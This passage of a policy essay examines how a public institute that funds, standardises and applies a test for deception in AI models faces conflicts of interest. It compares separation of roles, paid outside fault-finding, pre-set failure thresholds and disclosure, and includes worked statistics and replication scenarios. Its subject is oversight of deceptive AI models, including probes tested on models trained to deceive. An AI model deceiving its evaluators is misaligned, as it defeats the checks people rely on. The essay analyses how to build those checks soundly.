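A government could leave standards and assessment with the institute and move the grants to another body, such as a research council, in which scientists judge one another's proposals. If a council had funded the probe, the institute would have no award to defend. Having several funders also helps rival techniques, because a method that one panel rejects may appeal to another.

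A research council may prefer to fund new ideas when the assessor needs someone to repeat an old experiment. The regulatory staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem in 1971, when they had to ask another division for research money. An assessor that stops funding inventions should therefore keep a budget for confirmatory research.

Uma Kalkar and colleagues propose a more elaborate design for independent verification organisations (IVOs) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026). Their four starting principles are that findings are evidence, not verdicts; those who set rules do not apply them; those who apply rules do not police themselves; and those who pay for evaluations do not control them. An oversight body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs but would not carry out evaluations.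 Companies would pay compulsory fees into a pooled fund, and the fund's administrator would hire an IVO for each job through an independently selected committee.

The fund would have five accounts, for evaluations, replication and retesting, shared methods and training, public reporting, and administration. The account for shared methods would award time-limited grants, whose results everyone could use on equal terms. Kalkar and colleagues want the people who review these grants to have no part in designating or hiring IVOs.

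However, the fund would sit inside the oversight body, under separate governance. Kalkar and colleagues give efficiency as the reason. The arrangement satisfies the wording of their principle about rules, because legislators and standards bodies would set the rules, but it fits the principle's purpose less well. The oversight body would decide whether an IVO had justified its choice of method, so it might have to compare a deception probe financed by the fund it houses with a rival test that the fund had not financed.

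Separate governance makes this conflict milder than the imaginary institute's, especially if the oversight body cannot appoint the fund's board, but the separation is still only internal. The easiest remedy would be to move the methods account to a science funder and leave the money for hiring IVOs where it is. The proposal also lets a standards body serve as one of the institutions that test whether methods work. This creates a similar problem, because that body could validate a test and then write it into a standard.

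California has adopted part of the independent verification organisation (IVO) approach. Under SB 813, organisations can earn IVO status from a state agency, but developers do not have to hire one. AI Frontiers reported that the bill had failed, but Kalkar and colleagues list it as enacted in September 2026.

### Standards that name no technique

A sponsor cannot write its own probe into a standard that states only the required result. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) takes this idea furthest. Governments would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and companies would have to hire one of them. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to draw private money into new ways of checking AI, which they think the public sector is unlikely to build. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in this market.

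The government would no longer be a sponsor, but it would still have to check whether each private regulator achieved the outcome. That brings back the problem of deciding which test counts, and proving compliance can take a lot of testing. Suppose the standard allows deception in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. To be 95% confident that a model meets it, an assessor would have to judge about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations correctly and find no deception, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is just under 0.05.

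China has chosen fixed tests instead. Hadfield and Clark describe a standard that requires developers to keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not refuse. When questions are sampled, the model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first set and at most 5% of those from the second. An assessor has little discretion in scoring the answers, but the developer has plenty in choosing the questions. Hadfield and Clark say nobody knows how the rules will affect the quality and cost of AI systems.

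A performance-based standard for deception works best with a published list of acceptable tests and an open process for adding new ones. The list could include the institute's probe without requiring every other test to be judged against it.

### Paying people to find faults

Open contests to choose encryption standards get much of their criticism for free, but an institute would probably have to pay outsiders to look for flaws in a test for deception in AI models. It could set aside part of each grant for an outside team to try to make the technique fail, and promise in advance to publish the result. If the UK's £27 million fund set aside a tenth of its money, it could pay for 27 of these attempts at a hypothetical £100,000 each.

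The arrangement works only if the institute cannot choose lenient critics or cancel the work. Kalkar and colleagues propose a protected reserve for replication and retesting, which neither the funders nor the original evaluators could block. Jackson and colleagues list random assignment of evaluators, and arrangements that deliberately set the two sides against each other, as subjects for research. If a lottery picks the team from a list of qualified candidates, a researcher who hopes for another grant has less reason to be lenient.

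How the institute pays also matters. A bounty for each fault encourages people to search hard, but also to submit trivial or doubtful faults, and it is hard to verify that a deception test has missed a real case. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should not earn more for discovering more failures. That seems right for replications, which should be equally welcome whatever they find. Bounties make more sense for faults that anyone can check, such as a deception test that passes a model researchers trained to hide a password.

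Developers already have a reason to challenge false alarms, so the paid teams should concentrate on missed cases. Insurers could help find these if developers had to carry liability insurance, as AI Frontiers proposes. An insurer that has to pay when an approved model deceives its users would want to know which deceptive models the probe misses. This incentive is weaker for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the insurer.

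Fault-finding loses no knowledge and usually adds some. Its main weakness is that the institute can publish a damaging report and then explain it away, as the Census Bureau's critics think the Bureau did.

### Deciding in advance when a technique has failed

Before adding the probe to the standard, the standard-setter could define what counts as failure by fixing the number of independent trials, the lowest acceptable score and the date on which the probe will be removed unless it passes again. This would prevent the early stopping that caused the harm in the model of early adoption.

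Suppose the probe catches 80% of models that researchers have trained to deceive, and it fails if it catches fewer than 28 out of 40 in a later trial. A probe that is still as good as before has about a 4% chance of failing through bad luck. One that has slipped to 60% has about a 13% chance of passing. A higher pass mark would remove more bad probes but also more good ones. The institute has to set the mark before it knows which mistake would embarrass it.

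Reviewing tests only on fixed dates is not enough. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading companies, so a review every two years would come after about a dozen releases. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on thought that new evidence, such as a much more capable model, should also trigger an update. They were discussing risk models, but the point applies equally to tests. Fixed dates are still useful, because without them a review would happen only if somebody at the institute decided that the evidence had changed.

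Jackson and colleagues also note that thresholds set in advance probably require simpler and more repeatable methods. This could favor a crude test over a subtle one. If the sponsor writes the failure criteria, it can set them so low that its probe will never fail, so another body should write or at least approve them.

### Recusal and disclosure

Under a recusal rule, anyone who chose, mentored or helped to build the probe takes no part in judging it. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to stand aside if they or close relatives hold shares in the company. A public institute would need to define involvement more widely, but a very wide rule could exclude everyone competent to judge. Recusal also doesn't remove the institute's own stake, because the institute cannot stand aside from its own decision.

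Disclosure is cheaper and far more common than separating the roles. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, found it in virtually every policy meant to reduce harm from conflicts of interest. The evidence on whether it works is mixed, and some is quite discouraging.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of coins in jars with help from better-informed advisers. When advisers disclosed that they had a reason to exaggerate, they exaggerated more, and people did not discount the advice enough. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers did this to make up for the expected discount, and that some felt free to do it because they had given a warning.

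Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found the same pattern with 97 pairs of people. In each pair, the adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and knew that 409 were filled in, while the guesser saw only nine dots and had to estimate how many were filled in. The guesser earned $5 for coming within 10 of the right number. The adviser earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Advisers who kept this secret recommended numbers that were 29 too high on average, compared with 92 for those who had to disclose it. Guessers who were told trusted their advisers less, but still guessed 100 too high on average, compared with 14 without disclosure.

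The results changed when advisers could refuse the conflict of interest. In a second experiment, 63% accepted the payment scheme that rewarded exaggeration when they could keep it secret, but 33% did when they would have to disclose it. Average advice was 62 too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it. In a third experiment, 39% accepted the conflict when there was no disclosure, 16% when disclosure was required and 23% when it was optional.

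| Experiment | Measure | No disclosure | Compulsory disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers cannot avoid the conflict | Average error in advice | +29 dots | +92 dots |
| Advisers can refuse it | Share who accept the conflict | 63% | 33% |
| Advisers can refuse it | Average error in advice | +62 dots | +8 dots |

An institute that has already paid for the probe is like the advisers who could not avoid the conflict. Disclosure may do most good before the institute awards the grant, when it can still avoid the conflict. If the law required every standard to state who paid for the tests it relies on, the institute's director might leave that grant to another funder.

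These were one-off games between strangers for a few dollars. A developer's lawyers would give much more weight to a disclosed conflict than a participant who had seen nine dots. Reputation might also restrain an institute. Yet Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers with reputations to protect, and they too conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse. They add that disclosure may be unnecessary if advisers compete for clients, but a single public assessor has no competitors.

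One promising remedy is for an institute to print the outside team's report on the probe beside its own. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. Printing both reports would probably help readers more than a note that the institute had paid for the probe.

### When a replication fails

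Suppose the probe detected 80% of deliberately deceptive models in the trials that led to its inclusion in the standard. Eighteen months later, a foreign university repeats the trial on newer models, and the probe detects 22 out of 40. If it still detected 80%, a result this bad would occur about once in 3,300 trials, so chance is a poor explanation. But the university may have made a mistake or trained its models in an unusual way. Ten models on the market have passed the probe, and a decision on an eleventh is pending.

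**Full combination.** The institute funded the probe, wrote the standard and judges the models. Its researchers study the replication and soon find a real difference: the university used shorter questions. They decide that the result is not comparable and plan their own six-month trial. Meanwhile the standard stays in force and the eleventh model passes. Nobody has acted dishonestly, but the staff have looked much harder for faults in the replication than they did in the favourable trials. Accepting the result would also mean admitting that ten earlier verdicts might be wrong. If their own trial fails too, the institute can recover quickly because the same people understand the fault, can rewrite the standard and know which models to test again.

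**Full separation.** A science ministry funded the probe, a standards body adopted it and a licensing agency applies it. The agency has little to defend, since it passed the ten models under another body's rule. It is willing to test them again, but the standard requires it to use the probe. It writes to the standards body, whose committee meets in the spring and asks the ministry for advice. The ministry's grant has ended and the university team has moved on to other work. Everyone has an open mind, but nobody is responsible for finding out who is right, and the eleventh model passes here as well. If the agency has its own laboratory and the power to suspend a test, it can resolve the question in weeks. Without them, full separation could easily be slower than full combination.

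**A combined body with outside fault-finding and fixed review dates.** The institute holds all three roles, but under the standard, the probe fails if it catches fewer than 28 out of 40 in a registered outside trial. The result of 22 therefore suspends the probe automatically, and the eleventh model must take a backup test named in the standard, such as cross-examination. A lottery picks a second team, and the protected reserve funds its work. The institute's researchers can publish their point about the shorter questions alongside the replication, but they cannot use it to lift the suspension. If the second trial catches at least 28, the probe returns. Otherwise, it is removed from the standard and the institute must retest the ten models.

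The third design gives the best result here, but it can still be manipulated. A developer that disliked the probe could quietly pay for 25 trials and publish only a failure. Even if the probe were as good as ever, there would be about a 67% chance that at least one trial failed, so only trials registered before they start should count. Requiring two failures would almost never remove a sound probe, but a probe that had slipped to 60% would survive about 24% of the time. The reserve test might also be worse than the probe it replaces.

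### Choosing a design

A small country may not have enough experts for one good institute, let alone three bodies. The European Union tells countries that cannot sustain their own accreditor to use another country's as far as possible. Similarly, a small country could rely on a foreign institute's assessments and keep a few researchers to repeat some of the tests. It would have no probe of its own to defend, but the foreign institute's bias towards its own probe could affect the assessments the country relies on. Small countries could reduce that risk by sharing the cost of replications and choosing the outside teams together.

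In a young field with few experts, a combined body with paid fault-finding teams and fixed review dates seems the best choice. Splitting the experts among several bodies would waste them, and a broad recusal rule would exclude most of them. Finding critics is difficult, however. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators already share social networks and schools of thought with AI company staff. The fault-finding teams should therefore include people from older fields, such as statisticians, security researchers and forensic scientists, who have less reason to care which AI method succeeds. These outsiders will need time to learn the subject and will miss things at first.

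A binding licence needs more separation, because a developer cannot decline the test and a mistake can put a dangerous model on the market. The licensing body should not choose the grants for techniques it will judge, and someone outside it should hear appeals. It should have its own laboratory, a budget for confirmatory research and the power to suspend a test found to be faulty. People still need to look for faults in each test and review it on set dates, because a body that has used a test for years will be attached to it even if someone else paid to develop it.

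Some governments will start with a voluntary scheme and make it binding later. By then, a combined institute may have spent years funding its own tests. In that case, the licensing law should move the grants to another body before the first licence takes effect. If the law leaves the timing to the institute, the people who stand to lose the budget will decide when to give it up.
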